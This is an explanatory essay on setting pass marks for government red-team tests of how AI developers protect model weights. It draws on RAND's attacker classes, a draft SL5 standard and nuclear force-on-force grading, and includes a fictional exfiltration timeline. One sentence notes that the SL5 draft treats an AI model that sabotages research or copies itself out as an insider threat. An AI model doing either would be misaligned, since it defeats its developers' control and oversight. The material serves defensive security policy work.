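# How to score government attack tests of AI model weight protection

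## What a test of weight protection has to decide

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer feeds a network enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the network performs well. The resulting weights are stored in a large file, and anyone with a copy and the hardware to load it can run or alter the model.

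A government can test how well a developer guards its model weights by sending in a red team, a group with permission to attack an organisation as a real attacker would. Before the team begins, somebody has to set the success criterion, which defines what the team must achieve for the defence to have failed.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "joint AI red-team exercises". The phrase could cover attacks on a model's behaviour as well as on the servers that hold it, and the memorandum sets no pass mark for either.

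### What a thief gains

Model weights are cheap to use once someone has paid the high cost of training them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND on which most later discussion of the subject builds, compares the two costs. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding staff and infrastructure. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a fragment of a word. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These models and prices are old, but the gap between the two costs is why a copy of the weights is worth stealing. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes weights as the developer's accumulated investment in compact, executable form.

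A thief who has the weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND's researchers thought an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights. Sella Nevo, who led that research, called the remaining requirements "fairly small potatoes" in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

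The developer's safeguards also stop working once a model is stolen. A developer can monitor how customers use its model and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief runs the copy on private machines, which the developer can't monitor, and can remove the refusals with a little further training. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would soon be out of date. Nevo granted that this matters somewhat if the worry is economic competition between countries, though even then a theft might give the thief years of advantage. It matters much less if the worry is abuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

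### Where the copies are

One model usually exists in many copies. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect them: the training run, research on the trained model, internal use by staff, public access through an online interface, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. Public access spreads copies most widely. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, may be rented or housed in shared data centres in several countries, and *CloakLM* points out that the weights on them stay unchanged across millions of requests. Backups and stored versions from earlier in training are further copies. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops.

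An attacker needs only one copy of the weights. RAND therefore lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 routes to the weights, and the second of its five security levels already includes gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. This is at least feasible, because weights are discrete digital objects and a developer can in principle say where every copy is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research ideas, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. The organisers of a test have to state which copies the red team may target. If they confine it to the best-guarded cluster, a good result doesn't show whether a copy on a laptop is secure.

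### Stealing the file and imitating the model

Ordinary customers never handle a model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return answers. Someone who collects enough answers can train a second model on them, a technique called distillation. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but rivals also use it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that by September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, were warning of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation.

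Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes a White House memo from April, which says that imitation models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can look comparable on selected benchmarks. A stolen weight file does replicate the original's full performance.

Officials and experts do not always distinguish distillation from weight theft. RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes, and the June memorandum names it in the same clause as the protection of AI technology generally. A test of weight protection is clearer without distillation, because the defences against it are account checks and query limits, and a developer could be excellent at those but careless with the weight file, or the reverse. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a technical paper on the theft of weights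 from inference servers, also excludes distillation. Its attacker wants the actual weights and does not try to learn from samples of the model's output.

The technical term for taking the file is exfiltration. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), an entry in an open-source security glossary, gives the US government's definition, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". That definition covers the theft of a single email or of one byte of a terabyte file, and it doesn't provide a way to score an attack.

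### An attack compared with an audit

Many of the security checks that developers already undergo are audits. An auditor takes a list of controls, the measures an organisation has committed to having in place, and examines each one. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, part of the US government's rules for approving cloud services, uses the standard federal wording, under which assessors determine how far the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". It makes penetration testing, in which skilled people try to break in, a separate requirement.

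If a developer requires two employees to approve any access to the weights, an auditor would read the policy, inspect the settings and sample the approval records. A red team might telephone the second employee and talk him into approving, or find a backup that the rule does not cover. Both checks are useful, and a developer can do well on the audit and badly against the red team. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on 4 December that the White House had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor does not by itself ensure that anyone will test the protections by trying to steal the weights.

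An audit also comes with a scoring method, since the assessor can count the controls that work, but an attack test has no list of controls to count. The official definition of a red team, NIST's *red team* entry in the US standards institute's glossary, defines the team's objective as helping to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. It doesn't include a scoring rule, so anyone who wants a grade from the exercise has to add one.

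### Two facts that make scoring hard

A developer whose weights have been copied over the network still has the originals, and the model goes on answering customers as before, so the theft can go unnoticed. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019. Attackers whom investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence put a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The attackers had about 14 months of undetected access and copied a great deal, and the public still does not know exactly what they took.

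If the defenders report no theft, that is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was taken. In a staged attack, the red team can record everything it accessed and moved, so the organisers can score the exercise on facts that the developer might never learn in a real theft.

The other difficulty is that nobody can recall stolen weights. Unlike a stolen password, which its owner can change, they keep working, and the thief can copy them as often as he likes. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time "irreversibly leaked"; the press reports behind that count concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Even a competent response recovers nothing if it comes after the last necessary byte has left, whereas in many other kinds of security a slow response still limits the damage.

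### The parts of a criterion

A complete success criterion has six parts: a loss event, a quantity, a time limit, an attacker, an accepted form of proof and a form of verdict. Organisers who leave one out will have to decide it after the test, when everyone knows which side each choice favours.

The loss event is the point in the attack at which the weights count as lost. It could be when the red team can first read them, when the first data crosses the developer's boundary, or when a working model runs on an outside machine. When RAND had experts estimate how feasible each of its 38 attack routes was, it counted an attack as successful if the attack directly helped towards stealing the weights, even as one step in a longer chain. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. That definition works for comparing methods of attack, but as a pass mark it would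 fail a developer when one step succeeded, even if the next defence stopped the attack.

Quantity matters because weights are so large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that part of a model is far less valuable to a thief than the whole. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of a model a thief must take before the theft is dangerous, and compression complicates the question by reducing the amount of data the thief has to move. The size of the weights mostly helps the defender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on detecting weights hidden in a model's normal output, counts size as one of the defender's two main advantages. The other is that a model server does a narrow and predictable kind of work. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make a vast number of calls to the model every day, so there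 is a lot of traffic in which to hide stolen weights.

A test has to set both how long the red team can work and how quickly the defenders must notice and stop it. The response time means little unless the test also specifies when the clock starts. Both technical papers begin with an attacker who already controls the server that holds the weights. An exercise that starts there tests only the last barrier, and a response time measured from there will look much better than one measured from the first break-in.

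The criterion has to specify the attacker because no system resists everyone. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, which reproduces the federal text on penetration testing, such a test can determine how well a system resists adversaries "within specified constraints", such as time, resources and skills. A result is almost meaningless without those constraints, because a test by three people with two weeks and no inside help is different from a test by a well-funded team that has read the developer's source code.

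The most convincing proof that a red team can steal the weights would be to copy the real ones out, but that would create the uncontrolled copy the test is meant to help prevent. Organisers can instead accept a substitute, such as a dummy file of the same size, a marker planted beside the weights, or a record of the permissions the team obtained. Each substitute can be disputed. Defenders may object that having permissions is not the same as taking the weights, and a red team may object that the dummy file was protected differently from the real one.

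Finally, the verdict can be a pass or fail, a score, or a list of weaknesses with no overall grade. Officials deciding whether a developer may keep a dangerous model will want a pass or fail, but the engineers who have to repair the system will find the list more useful.

### A sample exercise

In a fictional exercise, a government red team attacks a developer whose model has 1 trillion weights. Each weight is stored as one byte, so the file is 1 terabyte. The organisers start counting hours when the team first gets into the developer's network.

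| Hour | Event | Weight data outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The red team gains a foothold in the network | none |
| 30 | It obtains an administrator's login | none |
| 50 | It gains read and write access to the weights | none |
| 52 | It begins exporting them at 200 megabits per second | export begins |
| 55 | An alert reaches the defenders | 270 GB (27%) |
| 58 | The defenders cut the connection | 540 GB (54%) |

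At 200 megabits per second, or 90 gigabytes an hour, the export moved 540 gigabytes in six hours, which was 54% of the file. The team moved half of that after the alert. Exporting the whole file at the same rate would have taken a little over 11 hours and ended shortly after hour 63. The defenders cut the connection about five hours before then.

Whether the developer passed depends on what counts as failure. The defenders stopped the export before a complete copy got out, but more than half the file is on a machine that the developer does not control. The red team spent more than two days in the network, and for the last eight hours it could read and overwrite every weight. The defence held if only a complete copy counts, but if access is enough, it had failed by hour 50, two hours before any of the weights moved.

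## The security claims a test would check

Developers and officials often describe the protection of model weights by naming the attackers it should stop. The usual terms come from RAND's report on weight security (2024), which divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A company that claims SL3 protection means that it can probably stop an OC3 attacker. Testing that claim requires knowing what resources an OC3 attacker has and what probability counts as "probably".

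### The five classes of attacker

RAND describes each class by the largest operation it covers.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional security experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
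| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
| OC4 | 100, with experience in hacking, spying, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

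RAND also gave each class a title, such as "amateur attempts" for OC1, but it defines the classes by resources and treats the titles as examples. This matters at the top of the scale, where the same agency could be an OC4 or an OC5 attacker, depending on how badly its government wanted a particular model. OC4 covers the "standard operations" of leading intelligence agencies, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of those a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that those countries care about most.

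Test organisers can reproduce some of these resources. They can hire ten experienced professionals, give them $1 million and several months, and start them outside the network. That would cover only part of OC3, though, because RAND also includes an insider in the class, such as a senior researcher, who has much less money and hacking skill but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two because stopping either one takes a similar investment, but it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer that holds off the ten outsiders learns little about whether it could stop the insider, so a test of an SL3 claim needs both kinds of attacker.

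State attackers are harder to imitate because the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation comes on top of infrastructure the agency already owns. This may include a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. RAND points out that one more attack costs such an agency much less than building the capability from nothing. A red team with $10 million and no zero-days would have to spend much of the money finding some, or the organisers would have to give it an equivalent advantage.

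RAND also measured attackers by their number of people, and AI has made that less informative. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, one person using it may do work that took a team in 2024. A test's description of its attacker should therefore list AI tools as well as staff and budget.

### The wording of the five levels

The table gives RAND's wording for each level and the main tests its summary lists for that level. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 developer also has to do everything listed for SL1 to SL3.

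| Level | A system that... | Main tests added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | External reviews; rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Continuous penetration testing; physical break-in tests; an elite, well-funded outside red team with access to designs and code |
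| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | Manual and automated attempts to export the weights; continuous research into attacks on the systems that give access to them |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable state attackers | An active search for serious unknown flaws |

A red team can measure little of this wording as written. "Thwart" comes closest to being measurable, once the organisers have decided what counts as a loss. RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry, so an attacker who altered the weights but took nothing would not count against the claim.

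"Likely" doesn't specify a probability. One developer could use it to mean that an attack would fail 6 times out of 10, another that it would fail 99 times out of 100, and both could claim SL3.

The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 use the word "most", which allows for some successful attacks. That is a large allowance, because a single theft is permanent. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of stopping any given OC4 operation and faces ten over several years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. There is therefore about a 65% chance that at least one attacker gets the weights, even though the developer's claim to stop most such operations would be true.

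SL5 has the most cautious wording, because it requires only that a claim of security be plausible. A red team can try to steal weights, but it cannot measure plausibility, which experts have to argue about. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed much more closely about SL1 and SL2. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary technology did not exist.

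Organisers can make a claim testable by filling in the missing values. For SL3, they might write that ten professionals with $1 million and four months, starting with no access, will not export a full copy of the weights. A red team can disprove that claim, but it is harder to say whether a failed attack supports the broader claim about OC3.

### Having the measures and stopping the attacker

A developer that claims SL3 may also mean that it has put in place the measures on RAND's list for that level, which RAND calls a benchmark. RAND's researchers drew up these lists by interviewing about 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and estimating how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally put a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it guards against. Eight methods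 scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer worried only about criminals and its own staff can ignore them. The researchers then revised the lists over several rounds of comments.

The benchmarks are therefore expert estimates of what would stop each attacker. RAND looked for real cases of every attack method and found them for the vast majority, which is good evidence that the attacks work. The evidence that a given set of defences would stop them is weaker, since RAND did not build an SL3 system and have ten professionals attack it. RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. It also warns that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so a developer could have nearly every measure on the list and still lose the weights through the one it lacked.

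The tests in the table are items on the same lists. A developer at SL3 is supposed to hire an elite red team, but RAND's summary does not specify what happens to the developer's level if that team gets the weights. Someone checking the list could mark the test as done whether or not the team succeeded.

A claim to have reached a security level also needs to name the asset it covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to research ideas and gave them a separate scale, because ideas need different protection. They suggest that a company could reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its ideas. If that company announced "SL4 security", a reader could easily assume it covered both.

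### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn one of these levels into requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is still a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026).

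The draft's attacker is RAND's OC5, with the same 1,000 people and $1 billion. The protected assets include research, software and the data that passes in and out of the models, as well as the weights. The draft covers tampering and disruption as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as an insider threat, but this version has no measures designed specifically for that.

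They define SL5 as a system that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions". This drops two parts of RAND's wording, "be claimed to" and the "most" before "top-priority operations". Read literally, it is a stronger claim, because it describes the system itself and doesn't allow for a few operations succeeding. It keeps RAND's "plausibly", which neither definition quantifies.

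The draft's 43 controls all adapt or add to existing US government security rules, mainly NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and custom chips. Its central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated network inside a single building where only approved code can run. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, so stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

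None of the draft's 43 controls requires a red team or a penetration test, and the draft sets no pass mark for an attack. This is partly because its scope is limited. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to also follow most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which have their own testing rules. The closest the draft comes to a testing requirement is a control on preventing exfiltration, which includes the standard NIST instruction to "conduct exfiltration tests". NIST leaves the frequency of these tests blank, and the draft does not fill it in or define a failed test.

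The data limit could serve as a pass mark if the draft gave a number. The draft tells developers to set the limit low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and lists the exact threshold as an open question. In the sample exercise, exporting the whole file would have taken about 11 hours. To make it take a year, the developer would have to cap all outgoing traffic at about 0.25 megabits per second, roughly 800 times slower. A red team could check such a limit in an afternoon by sending dummy data as fast as the hardware allowed.

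Some of the smaller requirements are already specific enough to test. The draft adopts the rules for US government rooms that hold highly classified material, which require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the material is in the open and within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. Developers must also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. These checks have clear results, but each covers one part of the defence, and an attacker will look for a way around all of them.

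The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a facility complies. Thiergart and colleagues list as unresolved whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance compared with government approval. An outside attack test would be one way to answer that question.

### What developers have committed to

By 2024, several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published policies that tie a model's safeguards to how dangerous it is. RAND noted that these policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be protected against, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

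Whether a successful attack disproves a security claim depends on which attackers the claim covers. In mid-2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy aimed to protect the weights of the company's most capable models from most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically. In RAND's terms, that covers most of OC3 but leaves out some of its insiders and the targeted state operations that make OC4 dangerous. The policy also provided for periodic testing by independent red-teamers, who could have stolen the weights by recruiting a well-placed engineer without disproving Anthropic's claim.

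The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels by name. They recommended security in line with SL2 for some dangerous abilities and went up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Using RAND's levels makes it easy to look up which attacker each level is meant to stop, but it also carries over RAND's vague terms "likely" and "most".

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires each company that signs it to set a security goal naming the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Two signatories can therefore name different attackers, so the same red-team result could count as a failure for one and fall outside the other's goal.

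### What governments check

The US government's main AI test measures how good models are at hacking, not how well their weights are protected. Executive Order 14409 created the classified testing process in June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to these models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Four months after the order, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework and that it was unclear which models were covered.

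A high score on that test means a model could do serious damage to other people's computers. This makes its weights more worth stealing, but the score doesn't measure how well the developer protects them. A developer could keep a copy of a high-scoring model on a poorly guarded server.

Proposals in Congress have addressed weight protection more directly. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill from a bipartisan group in the House, would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, audit the security measures that protect model weights. The bill would also require large developers to hire licensed outside organisations to verify that the developers follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer's framework excluded state attackers, this verification would not cover defences against them.

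An earlier bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would have the NSA write a security playbook for advanced AI. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*, the playbook would include ways to protect weights and counter insiders. The NSA would interview experts and visit facilities to prepare it. The playbook could help developers choose defences, but a visit doesn't test a facility's defences as an attack would.

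The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues covered in December, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar plan in which federal agencies would also publish a common scale of AI hazards and the safeguards required at each step. Such a scale could settle which models need to be safe from which attackers. RAND deliberately left that question open, and its levels show only what it takes to stop a given attacker. A government needs to answer it before failing a developer on an attack test, because the developer could otherwise reply that it never claimed to stop that kind of attacker.

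Outside government, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in November, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, that Washington should stop treating the security of leading AI companies as a private business decision and take responsibility for it as a matter of national security. More modestly, IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes letting AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights voluntarily join the NSA's existing partnerships with industry, so that the agency could help detect threats.

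The June memorandum on AI security is closer to an attack test than the hacking benchmark, the audit or the playbook, because it allows but does not require joint red-team exercises. Its deadline for developing the partnerships had passed by the end of October.

If the NSA helps run such exercises, one criticism of the hacking benchmark will also apply to them. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists article objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. The temptation to adjust the standard would be greater with an attack test, because an agency that wrote the success criterion, supplied the red team and announced the result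 could change the criterion after seeing how far its team got.

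## How the US nuclear regulator defined a lost exercise, and why it dropped the labels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, faces the same temptation because it sets the rule for who wins a staged attack on a plant, plans the attack and judges the result. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the agency has run these force-on-force exercises since 1991. A mock attack force with laser-equipped guns tries to reach and "destroy" the equipment that keeps the reactor safe, and the plant's guards try to stop it.

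Under the NRC's rule, a plant lost an exercise only if the attackers reached every item in a set of equipment that the inspectors had chosen beforehand. In April 2026 the agency's commissioners approved a staff proposal to stop labelling exercises as won or lost.

### Sabotage at reactors, theft at fuel facilities

Federal law requires the NRC to hold force-on-force exercises at least once every three years and to simulate, as closely as it can, the "design basis threat", which is the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covering 2025, describes this threat as a set of adversary characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms and tactics. It serves the same purpose as RAND's attacker classes for model weights, except that a nuclear plant can't choose which threat it must defend against.

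The NRC defines two of these threats. Power reactors must protect against radiological sabotage, in which attackers damage the reactor core or the spent fuel and may release radiation. Two fuel facilities, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, must protect against both sabotage and the theft or diversion of strategic special nuclear material, which is plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to at least 20% uranium-235. The theft threat covers only thefts of at least a set amount, which the regulations call a formula quantity.

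Stealing weights is more like stealing material from a fuel facility than sabotaging a reactor, because the attacker has to get something out. But the NRC wrote its public grading rules for reactor sabotage, so anyone using them to score weight theft has to adapt them. For fuel facilities, it mentions only "a similar process", and it doesn't publish the detailed inspection procedures for either kind of site.

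### How to derive a target set

The attackers must reach what is called a target set. The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), the chapter of its inspection manual that took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a target set as the "minimum combination of equipment or operator actions" whose loss would probably cause significant core damage, or drain the spent fuel pool and expose the fuel. Operator actions count because a worker who can open a valve by hand may save the core even after the pumps are destroyed, so the attackers would have to stop the worker too. The definition excludes "extraordinary actions", so a plant can't claim to be protected by assuming that its workers will act heroically.

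The NRC has a guide to working out target sets, but only plant operators and others with a need to know may see it, according to its notice *Target set Identification and Development for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). The general method is public. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that handles nuclear security, works through it for a hypothetical research reactor in its training slides *Research Reactor Sabotage Targets* (2025).

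A government first has to decide which consequence is unacceptable. It can name a condition of the plant, such as serious core damage, or a dose of radiation to people nearby. One European country uses a dose of 100 millisieverts at the site boundary. The NRC's definition uses a condition. The slides describe the choice as a policy decision for which the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends no method. They call conditions "generally conservative", and a condition is also easier to test because nobody has to model how far the radiation would travel.

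Analysts then list the radioactive material on the site that could cause that consequence and work out how an attacker might release it. The attacker could target the material directly, for instance by blowing up spent fuel, or start an accident and disable the systems meant to contain it, so that the reactor's own energy releases the material.

From these scenarios the analysts draw a logic tree, which has the same structure as the fault trees engineers use to study accidents. The unacceptable consequence goes at the top. Below it are the events that could cause it, joined by AND where an attacker needs several of them and by OR where any one is enough. At the bottom are single components that somebody could destroy or disable. For a loss of coolant at the hypothetical reactor, the tree reduces to one line:

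> loss of coolant = (coolant piping AND emergency cooling) OR beam tube OR (emergency cooling AND reactor pool)

Each group between the ORs is a target set, so this line has three. An attacker who wrecks the coolant piping must also disable the emergency cooling to complete the first set. The beam tube, a channel through the reactor's wall, is a target set by itself. Guards who protect the emergency cooling and the beam tube block all three ways of losing the coolant, even if they lose the piping and the pool.

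Finally, the analysts remove any set that the attacker in the design basis threat could not complete with the people, skills and explosives he is assumed to have. They match the components in the remaining sets to rooms and buildings, which may then get extra locks, alarms and barriers.

A government could draw a similar tree for model weights. The top of the tree would be an attacker holding a full copy outside the developer's systems. To take the weights from the main cluster, the attacker would need both a login that can read them and a route for getting the data out, as well as the key if the file is encrypted.

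In the reactor's tree, a spare cooling pump adds an AND, because attackers have to destroy it too. Redundancy has the opposite effect in this tree, where a spare copy of the weights adds an OR because a thief needs only one copy. Keeping five backups makes accidental loss less likely, but it also gives a thief five more target sets.

### Choosing the target and staging the attack

The NRC describes the exercise procedure in a background paper for its commissioners from early 2026. Inspectors spent two separate weeks at the plant. In the first, the planning week, they toured the site, studied the guards' written strategy and worked through attacks in tabletop exercises. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command advised them. The inspectors then chose what to attack and wrote a scenario to test suspected weaknesses.

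They gave the scenario to the mock adversary force, which turned it into a detailed plan and rehearsed. The plant's staff prepared the schedule of events and instructions for the controllers, who referee the exercise. In the two weeks between the visits, the plant could object that parts of the scenario were unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat.

During the exercise week, a second shift of guards fought the attackers while the normal shift kept protecting the plant. Both sides used laser gear and blank-firing weapons. "Simulated destruction" meant that an attacker reached a component and acted out destroying it, using electronic devices or other stand-ins for explosives. The chapter counts a component as lost if the attackers simulate destroying it or "compromise" it, but it doesn't define "compromise".

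The mock attackers came from the industry they were testing. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, managed one of the two teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra managed the other. The law requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest, and the agency relied on three safeguards. Its inspectors and the military advisers supervised the attackers to keep them independent of the plant. The agency also supplied standardised laser gear through the Energy Department and wrote the scenarios with little input from the plant.

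### The three outcomes

At the end the inspection team gave the exercise one of three grades. The manual chapter attaches different consequences to each.

| Outcome | What happened | Consequence for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the selected target set from simulated destruction and compromise | Inspectors assess any weaknesses they noticed under the ordinary security rules |
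| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed or compromised every component of the selected target set | A "Green" finding, a review of the plant's corrections and another NRC exercise |
| Indeterminate | Anomalies skewed the exercise so much that nobody could determine the outcome | Depending on how much the inspectors learned: a review of corrections, observation of an exercise the plant runs itself, or another NRC exercise |

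The every-component rule follows from the definition of a target set. If the set is truly the minimum combination, a plant with one component still working can probably avoid a meltdown. The attackers have then failed to cause the outcome that matters, even if they killed a dozen guards and destroyed two of three pumps.

The NRC used to grade exercises like that as "marginal". It added criteria for marginal performance to the chapter in July 2012. In its reports to Congress, the agency used the term when attackers simulated the loss of part of a target set but guards prevented the loss of the whole set. It recorded one marginal exercise in 2025. The January 2026 chapter, a complete rewrite, has no such grade. Under its definitions, a plant that lost two of three components would presumably count as effective, with the weakness recorded separately.

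The indeterminate grade protects the result from luck and from mistakes by the controllers, who referee the exercise. One of the NRC's examples is a control failure, such as a controller performing badly. Another is a win in which the guards used methods that the plant's strategy didn't anticipate and its training didn't cover. Such an exercise may be indeterminate even though the attackers never reached the target. The inspectors want to know whether the plant's plan works, and an improvised win is weak evidence of that because a different shift might not think of the same methods.

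Tests of weight protection need a grade like this at least as much. Suppose an engineer cuts off an export only because a colleague warned her that a test was under way. The red team failed to get the file because of the warning, not because of the developer's defences.

The "Green" in the table is the mildest of the four colours the NRC uses to rate inspection findings. It means very low significance, while white, yellow and red are worse. A plant whose guards failed to prevent a simulated meltdown therefore got the mildest rating, and the NRC took no further action on the finding once the plant had corrected the problem. This seems strange because a deficiency noticed during an effective exercise went through the ordinary security rules, which allow tougher enforcement if it is serious, while the chapter fixed the finding for a lost exercise at Green.

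The result of the sample exercise depends on how the organisers draw the tree, and they could in good faith draw it in either of two ways. They could define the target set as two protections, the control on who can read the weights and the control on what leaves the network. The red team defeated the first at hour 50 and the second at hour 52, when the export began, so the exercise would be ineffective from hour 52. Or they could make the second element the departure of the complete file. Only 54% of the file left, so the exercise would be effective, or marginal under the older scheme.

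The every-component rule also suits a reactor better than it suits model weights. A plant that keeps one pump running can repair the others and be as safe as before. But a country that steals part of the weights, as in the sample exercise, keeps that part, so its next attacker would need only the other 46%.

### How often plants lost

*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports the early results. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested (47%) failed to stop the mock attackers from reaching their objective, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has followed the programme for decades.

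Lyman puts the recent rate at about 5 to 10% of plants each year. The figures below come from the NRC's reports to Congress for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which count exercises rather than plants.

| Year | Inspections | Exercises | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 19 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 33 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

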